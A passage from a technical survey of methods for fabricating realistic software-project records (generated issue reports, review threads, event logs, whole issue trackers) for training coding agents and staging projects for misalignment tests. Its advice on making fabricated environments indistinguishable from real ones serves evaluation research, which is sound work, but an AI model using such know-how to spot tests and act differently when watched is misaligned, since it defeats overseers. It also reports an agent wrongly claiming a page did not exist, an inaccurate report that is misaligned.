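*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) reverses the order. A model first writes the issue, then an agent edits the code to create the bug. This suits a builder who needs a particular story. The pipeline also generates the projects themselves. It uses a failing test to confirm the bug, but the test shows only that the agent broke something, which may not be what the issue describes. A builder could check by following the steps in the issue and comparing the output with what the issue reports.

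### What the instructions ask for

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger pipeline, Scale-SWE, which produced 100,000 tasks from merged pull requests. Its instructions for writing issues differ from those of SWE-smith and R2E-Gym in several ways.

| | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym | Scale-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A change that breaks the current code | A commit that fixed something | A merged pull request |
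| What the model gets | Diff, failing tests, their output and one real issue | Commit message, diff, tests, output before and after the fix, and example issues | Pull-request description, diff, tests and a terminal in the repository |
| Style | Like the real issue, including its faults | Concise and concrete, in simple language | "Casual but professional" |
| Code that triggers the bug | If possible | Yes, a few lines | Yes, but it must not look like a test |
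| What the issue must not contain | The cause, the fix or the name of the failing test | The fix, or the names of test functions and files | The fix, or any file paths, internal names and line numbers that the pull-request description doesn't mention |

SWE-smith's instructions put the most emphasis on making issues sound like real people wrote them. If the example issue is badly structured or contains human "flavor text" or "fluff", the generated issue should be written the same way, even when this conflicts with the model's usual habit of being concise and helpful. Each issue gets its own randomly chosen example, so the reports should differ from each other.

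The examples come from SWE-bench Verified, though, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people selected partly for their clear problem statements. The model therefore imitates issues that are less messy than usual. It is also told to include a way to reproduce the bug wherever possible, but many real reports don't have one.

R2E-Gym's instructions favour solvable issues. They tell the model to describe the failing input, the nature of the failure and the expected result, and to avoid vague phrases such as "certain data". If several tests fail, the model should focus on the most informative one. An agent can start work on such a report immediately, but the reports look alike. Two published samples have the same five bold headings: title, description, example code, expected behaviour and actual behaviour. Real users could file similar reports if a project had an issue template, though some users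 would presumably leave sections blank.

The Scale-SWE issue has to be self-contained because the agent will have no other description of the task. The instructions also ask for the user's perspective, which can conflict with this requirement. A test may call a function that doesn't exist until the fix adds it. Unless the issue names that function, an agent could write a good solution and still fail the test. But a real user who asks for a feature would rarely know what the developers will name the function.

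Badertdinov and colleagues had the same problem with real issues, where tests sometimes used names that weren't in the issue. For each task, they generated a separate list of the functions and classes that the tests use, with a short description of each. A builder could put such a list in the agent's instructions and keep the issue in a user's words.

If the pull-request description is empty or vague, Scale-SWE instructs the model to use the diff to "hallucinate the likely error message or wrong output based on logic". The model has a terminal and could run the code instead. A slightly wrong guess may not matter in a training task, but in a staged project an agent that follows the report will see output that doesn't match it.

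Most issues in a staged project are background, so they don't need to be solvable like the issues in these datasets. If the agent has to fix one issue out of 200, the other 199 can lack reproduction steps, version numbers or any clear request, as many real issues do.

### What the training comparisons measure

Yang and colleagues tested whether generated issues are as good as real ones for training. They took 600 of the tasks that they had made by undoing pull requests, and prepared four kinds of issue text for them:

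- the original issue
- a generated issue
- the code and output of one failing test
- a fixed template filled in with facts such as the faulty file or the type of failure

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks with each kind of text. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 Coder with 7 billion parameters, on records of the successful attempts. They used 259 records for each kind of text because the templates produced only that many. Each trained model then attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

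| Issue text in training | Successful attempts by Claude | Tasks solved by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original issue | 319 | 7.8% (±1.8) |
| Generated issue | 328 | 7.7% (±1.5) |
| Failing test and output | 390 | 7.3% (±1.9) |
| Fixed template | 259 | 6.4% (±1.5) |

The gap between original and generated issues is less than one task in 500. But the margins of error of all four overlap, so the experiment doesn't clearly distinguish a real issue even from a filled-in template, and it could easily miss a difference between real and generated text.

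The effects on behaviour were clearer. The model trained with generated issues tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of 500 runs. The model trained with failing tests did so in only 127, because the attempts it learned from had started with a test that already showed the bug. With templates, Claude used 31% fewer distinct actions than with generated issues. Pasting a failing test into an issue may therefore change how the agent works as well as how easily it succeeds.

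Jain and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 400 successful attempts from each source. The model trained on real issues solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and the one trained on synthetic issues solved 27.8%. Their description suggests that the synthetic tasks also used generated tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the issue's wording.

Scale-SWE offers a less direct comparison. Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on each of three collections, and it solved 64.0% of SWE-bench Verified after training on Scale-SWE, 54.8% after SWE-Gym and 54.6% after SWE-smith. They conclude that real data is inherently more effective than synthetic data, but only the code changes in Scale-SWE are real. A model wrote its issues, whereas SWE-Gym uses issues that people wrote. The collections also differ greatly in size and variety, so the result is weak evidence about the effect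 of issue text. It does show that a model can train well on generated issues.

All of these experiments measure how useful the reports are for training, not how closely they resemble real issues. An agent could learn just as much from a report that no person would write. In the introduction to *SWE-smith*, Yang and colleagues claim that generated issue text "approximates real ones effectively", which goes further than their experiment supports. They are more careful in an appendix, where they say that using the tasks for evaluation would require a thorough analysis of how faithful the tasks are to real issues and pull requests.

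### Solution leakage

Whenever an issue report is generated from a code change, the model that writes it already has the answer. If the answer gets into the report, the task no longer tests whether an agent can find the fault.

Using the pull request's own description would be worse, because its author writes it after making the fix, for reviewers who need to know what changed. In pull request 52, a good description would be "Check for None explicitly, because 0 counts as false". An agent given that as its task would already have the solution. Zhao and colleagues reject raw descriptions for this reason, and also because descriptions may refer to internal material and many good pull requests have none.

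Telling the model to keep the solution secret doesn't always work. R2E-Gym's prompt includes this instruction, but one of its two published sample issues is titled "Calling `load()` Before `draft()` Causes `draft()` to Fail for JPEG Images". The issue text explains that the thumbnail function calls the two in the wrong order, which nearly gives away the fix. A user would have noticed a badly sized thumbnail or high memory use, not the order of two internal calls.

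The other sample gets the order of events wrong. It reports that a web framework rejects names containing both dots and colons "after merging branch '0.18'", contrary to the intention of "the recent commit". The model had the message of the commit that fixed the bug, and probably treated it as an earlier change that hadn't worked. In a fabricated project, this issue would describe its own fix as already made. The error message in the same report is much more convincing because it has "column" where it should have "colon", a slip that the model presumably copied from the program's real output.

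The pipelines differ in what they do about leakage:

- SWE-smith has no check for it, which is one reason why Yang and colleagues consider its tasks unsuitable for evaluation in their present form.
- In Scale-SWE, the model rereads its draft and answers three questions, including whether it has explained the logic of the solution. Zhao and colleagues also chose Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the writer because they found that it leaked much less.
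- Badertdinov and colleagues refined their instructions to prevent leakage, then filtered out suspicious descriptions after generation.
- Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, estimated how difficult each task was and removed those that were unsolvable or too easy. They worked with real issues, but the same filter would apply to generated ones.

The self-check in Scale-SWE has a gap because it permits any file name that appears in the pull-request description, which the researchers themselves distrust. Four doctoral students examined 100 random tasks and judged 94 valid. They assessed the environment, tests and issue together, so the other six can't be used to estimate the rate of leakage.

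Filtering by difficulty can catch a leak no matter how the issue is worded, but it also removes simple bugs whose descriptions leak nothing. It is expensive, too. Fu and colleagues spent about $576,000 on running agents and selecting tasks.

A builder with one important issue could check it with less effort by showing it to a model without the repository and asking for the fix. If the project is newly invented, the model can't have memorized the fix, so a precise and correct answer suggests that the issue reveals too much. The check is less reliable for a famous public project, because the model might have memorized the fix.

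Real issues can also reveal the solution. Aleithan and colleagues found that the issue or its comments gave away the solution in about a third of the SWE-bench tasks that one AI agent solved. Fu and colleagues show a real issue that names both the file and the string to change, and they treat such trivial tasks as a frequent problem, along with patches that don't resolve the issue they are paired with. Separate figures for comments are hard to find, but the rate could well be high, since maintainers often suggest fixes in them.

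A tracker in which no reporter proposes a fix would therefore be unrealistic. A correct fix does no harm in a closed issue, because the code already contains it, but it spoils a test of skill if it appears in an open issue that the agent has to solve. This may matter less in a misalignment test, where the bug is often only a reason for the agent to be in the repository. Background issues can also contain incorrect suggested fixes, which these pipelines don't supply because they are designed to report symptoms accurately.

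### One post and nothing below it

The procedure generates only the opening post of an issue. For issue 41, it could generate the user's report of the crash, but not the maintainer's question about the version, the user's answer or the "bug" label.

The newer pipelines have the same limit. Scale-SWE and *SWE-Hub* both generate a problem statement for an agent, and SWE-rebench V2 does the same for its pull requests without issues. *SWE-at-Scale* (October 2026) also generates issues from past bug fixes. Their developers have little reason to add comments, because an agent can solve the task without them and each comment could leak the fix.

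The reports are also too reliable. Every one describes a fault that a test has confirmed, so nobody reports a problem that exists only on their own computer, mistakes a feature for a bug or asks a question. Support requests and ideas for new features have to be generated from something other than a confirmed fault, although Scale-SWE can turn a pull request that adds a feature into a request for that feature.

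SWE-smith's reports also lack history because it creates all its bugs in a single recent version of each project, which avoids the work of installing older ones. Yang and colleagues warn that when they reuse an original issue with this newer code, its line numbers are probably somewhat off. Generated reports avoid that mismatch, but all those for a project describe the same version. A tracker that covers three years needs reports from many versions, and the builder would have to run the tests on each version.

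Duplicate reports are probably the easiest part to add. Many of SWE-smith's bugs break several tests, so a builder could generate two reports of one bug from different failing tests and different example issues. The reports would describe different symptoms in different styles, as real reports of the same bug often do. But someone also has to notice the duplicate and point it out in a comment, which the procedure has no way to write.

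## How can a whole thread be kept true to the code?

A model can write the replies below a generated issue from top to bottom, basing each comment on everything above it. The replies will then fit together, but if the reporter invents a version number, the maintainer will probably repeat it. An event log, which is a structured record of what happened in the simulated project, can prevent this. A program decides what goes into the log, and the model only puts the events into words.

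### Software decides, a model writes

Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge*, describes an open-source program that builds the records of an invented company in this way, including tickets, pull requests, chat messages, emails and meeting transcripts. Ordinary code keeps track of who works there, who owns each ticket and which systems are failing. A simulated day goes roughly like this:

1. Language models that act as department planners propose events in a structured format.
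2. A validator, which is a fixed set of rules, accepts or rejects each proposal. It rejects an event that involves someone who doesn't exist, for example, or a celebration while the company's systems are in bad shape.
3. For each accepted event, the program puts the relevant facts into a prompt, and a model writes the text.
4. The program adds the event to the log using its own facts and stores the text separately.

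Each log entry contains the time, the type of event, the people involved, any ticket or pull request numbers, and the facts at that moment. Later events depend only on the log, so a mistake in a comment can't affect them.

Every employee also has a clock. When people work separately, the program moves only their own clocks forward. When one person responds to another, it first sets both clocks to the later of the two times and then adds the time the response takes:

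*t*<sub>reply</sub> = max(*t*<sub>contributor</sub>, *t*<sub>maintainer</sub>) + Δ

Suppose a contributor pushes a commit at 15:30, when the maintainer's clock shows 14:10. If the review takes Δ = 20 minutes, counting from the push, its timestamp is 15:50. This method puts every reply after what it answers, but it doesn't make the delay realistic. A builder would have to choose Δ to match the waits in real projects, which often last days.

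For a code review, the model returns a comment and, in a separate field, a verdict of either "approved" or "changes_requested". The program reads only the verdict, so if it is "changes_requested", the pull request goes back for another revision even when the comment is full of praise.

The model's output therefore determines one fact, whether the pull request passes. This seems to conflict with Flynt's statement that model output never fills a field in the log. A builder who needs a particular outcome can set the verdict in advance and prompt the model for a comment that fits it.

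The log also lets a builder who dislikes the wording of one thread regenerate only that text from the finished log. This is better than rerunning OrgForge, which repeats the same departures, hires and incidents if the settings and random seed are the same, but writes different prose each time and may vary the planners' choices of daily activities.

### The experiment with ten incidents

Flynt tested the approach on ten invented incidents, such as a failure in a company's database. For each one, he compared OrgForge's documents with those from two simpler methods, which each produced five documents from a short brief about the incident. In the chained method, the model saw all the earlier documents when it wrote the next one, while in the parallel method it wrote each document separately.

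The main measure was fidelity, which is the agreement between a document and a list of known facts:

fidelity = 0.35 × *s*<sub>entity</sub> + 0.45 × *s*<sub>entailment</sub> + 0.20 × *s*<sub>numeric</sub>

The entity score is the share of the listed people and identifiers that appear in the document. For the entailment score, a separate language model judges whether the document implies each listed fact. The numeric score measures whether the numbers agree to within 15%. Flynt also measured entity agreement, which concerns the people, ticket numbers and software that the documents mention.

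| | OrgForge | Chained | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents per incident | 19.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Entity agreement | 0.992 | 0.850 | 0.647 |
| Fidelity | 0.996 | 0.540 | 0.532 |

Chaining made the documents agree with each other much more, but it hardly changed their agreement with the facts. Flynt attributes this to consistent hallucination, which leaves the whole set of documents coherent but wrong.

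A generated thread is a chain of this kind, because a reply has to follow from the comments above it. Suppose issue 41 wrongly states that the crash began in version 1.4. The maintainer adds the label "regression", and the contributor searches the changes in 1.4 and thanks the reporter in the pull request for narrowing it down. A checker that compares these texts with each other finds no fault, because the error is visible only to someone who runs version 1.3 and sees that it crashes too.

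Hiding the earlier comments from the model would break the conversation, so the better remedy is to supply the facts again with every comment.

### Does the experiment support the claim?

Flynt did not measure the methods in the same way, which weakens the comparison between 0.996 and 0.540. He scored OrgForge's documents against the log entry that opened the incident, and the others against their brief. If the brief contained more facts than the log entry, or facts that are harder to express in a short ticket, the other documents would score lower for that reason alone.

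The formula also penalizes an omission much like a falsehood. A document that mentions half of the entities, implies half of the facts and gets every number right scores 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.60, even if every sentence in it is true. Flynt gives the three component scores only for OrgForge, and he doesn't count how many facts the other methods invented. Since those methods were given the brief, they may have left out a lot and invented little. The chained documents could then have agreed because they repeated the same few facts. Consistent hallucination is a real risk, but the experiment doesn't measure how often it happens.

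Entity agreement has a similar problem. According to the note under the results, OrgForge's score is the share of mentions that match the log. The other two scores compare documents in pairs, dividing the number of entities that both mention by the number that either mentions. Under this second method, a ticket that names one engineer and a chat thread that names the same engineer and a colleague score 0.5, although both may be correct. The note conflicts with another part of the paper, where Flynt describes comparing OrgForge's documents in pairs too and argues that this put OrgForge at a disadvantage. The comparison between chained and parallel documents is safer, since he scored both the same way.

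OrgForge's prompt for a code review includes the pull request's title and author, the linked ticket, whether the problem has occurred before, and the reviewer's areas of expertise, but no diff. Its inventory of outputs contains pull requests with review comments but no source code, so a comment about a particular line refers to code that doesn't exist.

This doesn't affect the fidelity score. Pull requests got a perfect 1.000 on all three components because the reference facts are about the incident, not the code. The tolerance for numbers is also too loose for software. If a comment reports 12 passing tests and the log has 13, the two would count as agreeing because the difference is under 8%.

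Pull requests are a small part of OrgForge's output. A 60-day simulation of a company that began with 41 employees produced 4,788 documents, including 53 pull requests and 3,158 chat threads. The method suits facts about people, dates and outages, which exist only because the simulator made them up. How code behaves doesn't depend on what the simulator records, so a log entry such as "fixed the crash" can be false if nobody ran the code.

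### Comments written about an actual revision

Closing this gap requires giving the model the code that the reviewer is supposed to be reading. Three projects do something close to this, though they do it to train or test automatic reviewers rather than to fabricate threads.

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) describes a method that starts from two real versions of a pull request. If *B* is the repository before the change, Δ<sub>I</sub> the author's initial patch and Δ<sub>M</sub> the merged one, the two versions are:

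*S<sub>I</sub>* = *B* ⊕ Δ<sub>I</sub> and *S<sub>M</sub>* = *B* ⊕ Δ<sub>M</sub>

Here ⊕ means applying a patch. A model gets both patches and the original request for the change, but not the human review. It comments on the initial version, using the merged version as evidence of what was wrong. In one example, it identified a possible build failure that a human reviewer had also raised.

Most pull requests in a fabricated project have no earlier version to draw on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sphinx*, had GPT-4o invent one:

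1. From the description and diff of a real merged pull request, the model writes an instruction that summarises what the change should achieve.
2. From this instruction and the original code, it writes its own version of the change.
3. It compares its version with the merged code and turns the differences into review comments.

They started with about 200,000 pull requests and ended with about 45,000, each of which changed a single file. Twenty people rated 30 examples on points such as whether the comments matched the code changes, and the average score was 4.13. The researchers don't state the scale in the main text, but such scores usually run from 1 to 5. The published steps don't include running either version of the code. Two correct solutions can differ, so some comments may criticise a correct version.

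*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) starts from SWE-bench tasks, finds the earlier pull request that introduced each bug, and pairs that pull request with a review comment based on the issue later filed about the bug. The comment describes a real defect, but if a builder inserted it into the original thread, the maintainers would appear to have merged a bug they knew about. That can happen, though someone would probably mention the earlier comment when the issue was filed.

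In all three methods, the comments are written with hindsight. The prompt in *Diffs Are Cheap* even asks the model to explain how the later change addresses each concern, which no reviewer could know at the time. Every comment also comes from a difference between two versions, so every comment leads to a change, unlike in real reviews.

A builder could reduce the hindsight by splitting the work between two models. The first compares the two versions and notes the concern in a few words, such as "0 is ambiguous". The second sees only the earlier version and this note, and writes the comment. To get comments that lead to no change, the builder can ask for remarks on code that is the same in both versions.

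### A procedure for whole threads

None of these systems both generates a complete thread, with replies and several revisions, and checks it against the code. The following procedure, inferred from the published work, combines their parts with an event log. Its effect on realism is untested.

1. Write every revision as real code and commit it, including the flawed ones.
2. Run the tests on each revision and save the output.
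3. Put each push, test run, review and merge into the log, with the hash of the commit concerned.
4. For each comment, give the model the revision that was current at that moment, the thread so far and the relevant log entries, but nothing later.
5. Check the comment with a script and regenerate it if it fails.

If the builder later changes a revision, everything that refers to it must go through steps 2 to 5 again, as must any replies to a regenerated comment.

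Most of the checks are simple, but each has gaps:

| Claim in a comment | Automatic check | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| A file path | The file exists in that revision | A wrong description of what the file does |
| A line number | The line exists and matches any code the comment quotes | A correct quotation with a false explanation |
| A name in the code | The name exists somewhere in the repository | An ordinary word that happens to match |
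| A test result | It equals the saved output | A wrong reason for a failure |
| Behaviour, such as "returns 0" | A short program tries it | Claims too vague to test, such as "this is slow" |

The check on names has to cover the whole repository. Farrag applied a fixed set of rules to 92,042 review comments on pull requests by agents and found that 6.5% named an existing item outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the rules miss many references. One reviewer, commenting on an agent's documentation edit, recommended a function defined in a file that the pull request did not touch. A script that searched only the diff would reject that comment, although the reference is an unusually good sign that the reviewer knows the project.

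Farrag also had to allow for accidental matches. A large repository contains so many names that an ordinary word in a comment may well be one of them, so he used controls matched for repository size to estimate how often this happens. Earlier researchers handled this by accepting a one-word function name only if it came with parentheses or the name of its class. A builder can test a checker by running it on comments paired with the wrong revision, and if most of them still pass, the checker isn't much use.

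Name checks also can't catch a false comment that cites nothing specific. *HalluJudge* (2026) gives the example of a generated comment that warns of SQL injection, an attack on database queries, when the diff has no database queries. It calls this context misalignment, where a comment is fluent and well formed but doesn't fit the change. Earlier work found that general methods of detecting hallucinations, such as measuring a model's uncertainty, perform poorly on review comments. *HalluJudge* proposes a detector that doesn't need a human comment to compare against.

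A detector that looks mainly at the diff would still miss some errors. In the example of pull request 52, a change in a different file made the approval false, and only running the program reveals that.

### Speakers who know only their own part

A comment can describe the code correctly and still not fit the person who posts it. For example, a bug reporter with no copy of the repository can't have tested the fix.

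*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) tests coding agents that solve SWE-bench tasks by talking to a simulated user. The model that plays the user gets the text of the issue and a short description of a personality, but never the solution, the tests or the comments on the issue, so it has little opportunity to give away the fix. It also has no terminal and no access to the code.

The model that drafts a reply then checks it against a list of 11 violations and rewrites it if necessary. The violations include claiming to have run code, pretending to have read code that isn't visible in the conversation, inventing an answer, and talking too much.

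Human annotators checked 120 dialogues. The self-check raised the share without faults from 82.5% to 97.5%, and the share in which the user stayed within the limits of the environment from 87.5% to 99.2%. It is a bit surprising that a model can correct itself this well, but the rule about running code has no exceptions, so violations are easy to spot.

A review thread needs a more flexible rule, because contributors and reviewers do run code. The rule could allow a claim such as "Tried it with two empty files" only if the log contains such a run, by that person, on that revision. King and Flanigan's stricter rule could still apply to the reporter until the log shows that the reporter has installed the new version.

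Some of their other instructions would also make a thread less tidy. The user should type as little as possible and can skip some questions if the agent asks many at once. In one dialogue, the user answered only two of a long list of questions, and the agent never followed up on an important one. But there are only five personality descriptions, too few for a project with dozens of contributors.

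What a person wants matters as well as what they know. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) had a model infer each user's intents from recorded sessions between real users and coding agents. An intent is a result or piece of information the user wanted, with criteria for when it is satisfied and sometimes conditions under which the user raises or drops it.

During a new session, the simulator checks these conditions after every turn. An intent can be blocked, open, raised, dropped or abandoned, and the simulated user speaks only about intents that apply.

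The system imitates people who talk to an agent, but its structure would also work for imitating a reviewer. In pull request 43, the maintainer wants callers to be able to distinguish an empty folder from a folder of empty files, and raises this only if the code returns 0 for both. If the builder regenerates the first revision and it already returns `None`, the maintainer has no reason to complain. Dropped and abandoned intents also leave some points in a thread unresolved.

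Kim and colleagues tested the simulator on 89 recorded sessions. A language model rated how closely the simulator's replies resembled the real user's in content and style, from 0 to 100. Single replies scored 53.2, and sets of three consecutive replies scored 44.9. The best competing simulator had the user's actual later messages in its prompt and still scored only 51.3 and 40.4. So even with a recording to work from, simulators fall far short of reproducing the people they imitate, and the resemblance weakens as a conversation continues.

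The researchers also tested whether the simulator reacts to what an agent does. They replayed each session with one agent that avoided the actions the real user had objected to and one that repeated them. They scored each agent on how much of the user's work it completed and how few messages the user had to send. If the simulated user responds sensibly, the careful agent should do better. It won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half, significantly above chance. With the competing simulators, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, not significantly different from chance in any case.

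In 52.2% of the replays, the simulated user still asked at least once for extra work that the real user never requested, such as running the checks again. In 33.1%, the user asked for something too early. A simulated reviewer that made the same errors would ask for more than a busy maintainer does and would sometimes raise a problem before it appeared in the code. Giving the model only the current revision may reduce early requests, but probably not excessive ones.

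### When nobody answers

A missing reply in a fabricated thread could be deliberate or a generator failure. The text looks the same in both cases, so the log has to record which it is.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), a test for agents that search company records, includes a method for recording responses that never came. The builder lists pairs of events, such as a serious incident and the report that should follow it. If the log contains the first event but not the second within a set time, the program creates an absence record, which lists the missing response and the places someone would have to check to confirm that it is missing. Flynt used a version of the OrgForge company with 22,530 events and 19 kinds of pairs, some of which involve pull-request reviews.

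For a fabricated tracker, the pair could be a review request and a review. The absence record then constrains later text. If Priya never reviewed pull request 43, no one should thank her for the review in another thread, and a script can search for such mentions. The builder can also use the list of places to see where else a reply might turn up by accident, such as in the company's chat.

GroundEval has a similar rule for what a person could have known on a given date. The rule counts only documents that already existed and that the person's role allowed them to open. A builder could apply this rule when assembling a prompt, so that a reviewer in March can't refer to an outage in April.

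One of Flynt's cases shows why a model that only reads the text is a poor substitute for such records. An agent was asked whether an employee had been involved in creating a certain page on a certain day. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that it didn't exist. Flynt gave two language models the question and the answer, but not the log. They scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85, and one praised the agent for checking all the activity on that date. GroundEval compared the answer with the log and gave it 0.

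Like those judges, a model that reviews a generated thread without the log and the code can check whether the comments sound reasonable, but not whether a missing review is intentional or whether `return 0` was ever in the file.

Agents also have difficulty noticing what is missing from the records. On 39 questions of this kind, the agent had an average answer score of 0.359 when it could search the records, compared with 0.487 when it had only the question. If a misalignment test depends on the agent noticing that nobody reviewed a dangerous change, the agent may miss this, so the builder should check which threads it opened before drawing conclusions from its behaviour.

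## How is an entire tracker populated?

Before generating any text, the builder needs a plan of activity that sets how many threads the project has, when they appear and who writes in them. Repeating the procedure for a single thread doesn't settle these questions. If a new issue arrives every 36 hours and each one gets three comments, an agent that lists the issues can see the pattern without reading any of them.

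### Activity without text

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, challenged teams to simulate user activity on GitHub in its SocialSim programme. *Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (Blythe, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2019) describes the work of one of the winning teams. The team used records of public activity from August 2017 and the second half of January 2018 to simulate February 2018, then compared the result with the real activity that month. About 3 million simulated users performed 30 million actions on 6 million repositories. A run took around 20 minutes on one machine, partly because the simulation didn't generate any text.

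The ten types of event were creating a repository, branch or tag, deleting one, pushing commits, commenting on a commit, opening an issue, commenting on an issue, opening a pull request, commenting on its code, forking a repository (making one's own copy) and watching a repository (giving it a star). For each event, the program recorded the time, type, user and repository. A record might show that user 812 commented on an issue in repository 77 at 14:05, but not which issue. A builder who wanted threads would have to assign each comment to a thread.

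The team tried six models of how users behave:

| Model | How it produces events |
|---|---|
| Null | Repeats the previous two weeks with new dates |
| Baseline | Draws the event type and the repository separately from the user's own history |
| Ground-event | Draws the event type and repository as a pair from that history |
| Preferential attachment | Works like the baseline, but users star and fork what popular neighbours have worked on |
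| Link prediction | Estimates from the whole network which users and repositories will interact |
| Bayesian | Picks a user, a kind of event and a repository in turn, and can create new users |

The ground-event model is just a matter of counting:

*P*(*e*, *r* | *u*) = *n<sub>u,e,r</sub>* / *n<sub>u</sub>*

Here *n<sub>u</sub>* is the number of past events by user *u*, and *n<sub>u,e,r</sub>* is how many of them were of type *e* in repository *r*. If 30 of someone's 100 past events were issue comments in one repository, about 30% of that person's simulated events will be too. If someone reports bugs in one project and writes code for another, the baseline may wrongly have them push code to the first.

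No model was best on every measure. Models based on each user's own history matched the number of issue events per repository much better than the null and Bayesian models did. But the null model did better at predicting the 500 most popular repositories, about 30% of which changed from month to month. It also had one of the two lowest errors for the number of people contributing to a repository each day, although according to the paper's discussion, the models based on individual histories did well on contributors.

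A builder can use the null model's method by taking the event times from a real project of similar size, shifting them by a whole number of weeks so that weekends stay in place, and assigning the events to invented people. This keeps bursts and quiet spells that the builder would probably not think to invent. Models that give each user a constant rate of activity, as Blythe and colleagues' history-based models do, are unlikely to produce a week in which a broken release brings in 40 reports. The builder still needs to check the copied timeline for public holidays, and a timeline from a famous project might be recognisable.

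### Regulars and newcomers

In the same data, more than half of the users active in a given month had also been active the month before, and they produced four out of five events. More than three-quarters of the 200 most active users stayed in the top 200 from one month to the next. New users accounted for almost 20% of events, and almost half of the accounts active in 2017 had been created that year. If every account in a fabricated tracker dates from the project's first week, an agent that looks up profiles could notice.

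In 88% of cases, a user's first action on a repository was to star, fork or create it. Someone who files an issue may therefore have starred the project months earlier, but this matters only if the agent can see stars and forks.

To choose who acts next, the Bayesian model ranks users by their past activity and lets older activity fade with a half-life of 30 days. In symbols, a user's weight is

*w<sub>u</sub>* = Σ 2<sup>−*d*/30</sup>

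where the sum runs over the user's past events and *d* is the age of each event in days. Ten comments from today count as 10, and ten comments from 60 days ago count as 2.5. In a fabricated tracker, this rule would produce a core of regulars whose members drift away after a busy period. Blythe and colleagues also found that one month of history was usually the best amount to learn from, because behaviour across GitHub keeps changing.

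Activity is also spread very unevenly between projects. Among repositories with at least 291 pull requests, the number of pull requests follows a power law with an exponent of 2.54, so about a third of them have at least twice that many. Stars are distributed even more unevenly, with an exponent of 1.81.

These figures describe GitHub as a whole. The researchers found that simulating tens or hundreds of thousands of users gave inconsistent and often misleading results. The copied timeline is therefore safer for a single project with 60 participants, where there is little reason to expect the same percentages.

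### One company in 66 products

Era by Eon, a hosted service, generates a tracker together with the rest of an invented company. Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026), who work at Eon, describe it in *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*. The user specifies the company's industry and size, whom it sells to, which software it uses, and a random seed. Ordinary code uses these inputs to build an entity graph, a single structure containing all the employees, customers, sales, support tickets, calls and chat messages. Simulators of 66 business products, including Jira, then each show the part of the graph that the real product would store. The simulators never exchange data, but their data is consistent because it all comes from the same graph.

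Employees are created first, each with a manager, a hiring date and a home country that determines holidays and working hours. Some have already left, but the records they created remain. Later events follow the working patterns of the people involved, with 78% during local business hours and 6% at weekends. Activity rises towards the end of each quarter, and no call about a sale takes place before the sale begins. These proportions may suit a private company's tracker, but volunteers on an open-source project probably do more in the evenings and at weekends.

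Era also handles random numbers in a way that other builders could copy. A random number generator produces a fixed sequence from its seed, so if an extra comment on issue 12 uses a number, everything generated afterwards changes. Era gives each of its 21 subsystems a separate sequence. For many single values, it instead computes the number from a key that combines the value's purpose, the company's seed and the record the value belongs to. With this method, a builder could add a comment or rename a reporter without changing unrelated threads.

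Era generates text by filling templates with vocabulary from the chosen industry. Every event has one topic, so a ticket's title, description and comments agree. Using templates also avoids the made-up version numbers a language model might produce. But none of the 21 subsystems is for source code, so the Jira issues apparently have no diffs or commits behind them. Era therefore solves the problem of scale but doesn't address comments that misdescribe code.

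*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) describes one generated company, a large financial-technology firm with 9,880 Jira issues, 3,000 support tickets and 1,918 chat messages. The generator labels it as having 1,000 employees, but only 40 of them have records, and 17 of those work in engineering. That is 581 issues per engineer, which would take nearly four years at three a week. This is possible, but it is odd that the other 960 employees have never filed anything and that there is only about one chat message for every five issues. The open-source projects that Liu and colleagues studied had nearly one account per issue.

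A language model could write 9,880 opening posts for about $250 at the 2.5 cents per issue that Yang and colleagues paid, so cost is not the main reason to use templates at this scale. Keeping the posts consistent with each other and with the company would be harder than paying for them.

### Planted flaws

Era plants flaws in 3% of records, including duplicates, empty fields and inconsistent spellings. That is low for an issue tracker, where more than a third of reports lack steps to reproduce the problem. Issue trackers also have different kinds of flaws. A duplicate customer in a sales database is typically a misspelled copy, whereas two people who report the same bug describe it in different words.

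Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *SynthCorp*, describe a Google program that generates company databases and documents. They object to adding errors to clean data afterwards, because nothing in the company's history would then explain the errors. The program schedules repeating routine events, such as daily sales, on a virtual calendar, along with disruption events, such as a new accounting policy, that change how the routine works. In their example, a coffee shop starts recording customers' milk choices on day 3, so earlier sales have no entry for milk, and a memo announces the change. The program also checks that each disruption affects something that exists and falls within the simulated period.

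The researchers tested this on databases, but the idea would transfer easily to issue trackers. If the project adopts an issue template in March, older issues will lack its headings. If a release breaks the installer, 15 people may report it within two days, several of them without searching first, and a maintainer will close most of the reports as duplicates. Unlike flaws added at a uniform 3% rate, these cluster around events that the agent can read about elsewhere in the project.

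### From 60.3 to 99.1

Gruenbaum and colleagues had no real company to compare with Era's output, so they built a scorecard with 28 checks in five groups and a detector that searches for typical marks of generated data. They generated 23 companies twice with the same seeds, once with the generator's older settings and once with the new ones, and measured both versions.

| What the checks cover | Companies scored | Older settings | New settings |
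|---|---|---|---|
| Single fields, such as ticket priority | 5 | 63.6 | 97.7 |
| Relationships, such as customer size and deal value | 5 older, 7 new | 54.9 | 97.1 |
| Timing | 23 | 83.2 | 99.7 |
| Concentration of activity among customers | 4 | 36.6 | 93.9 |
| Text | 23 | 34.3 | 98.6 |
| Overall | 23 | 60.3 | 99.1 |

The concentration check sorts customers by number of tickets, calculates the share of tickets that belongs to the busiest 10%, and compares that share with a reference value. A builder could do the same with the accounts in a fabricated tracker, using a real project as the reference.

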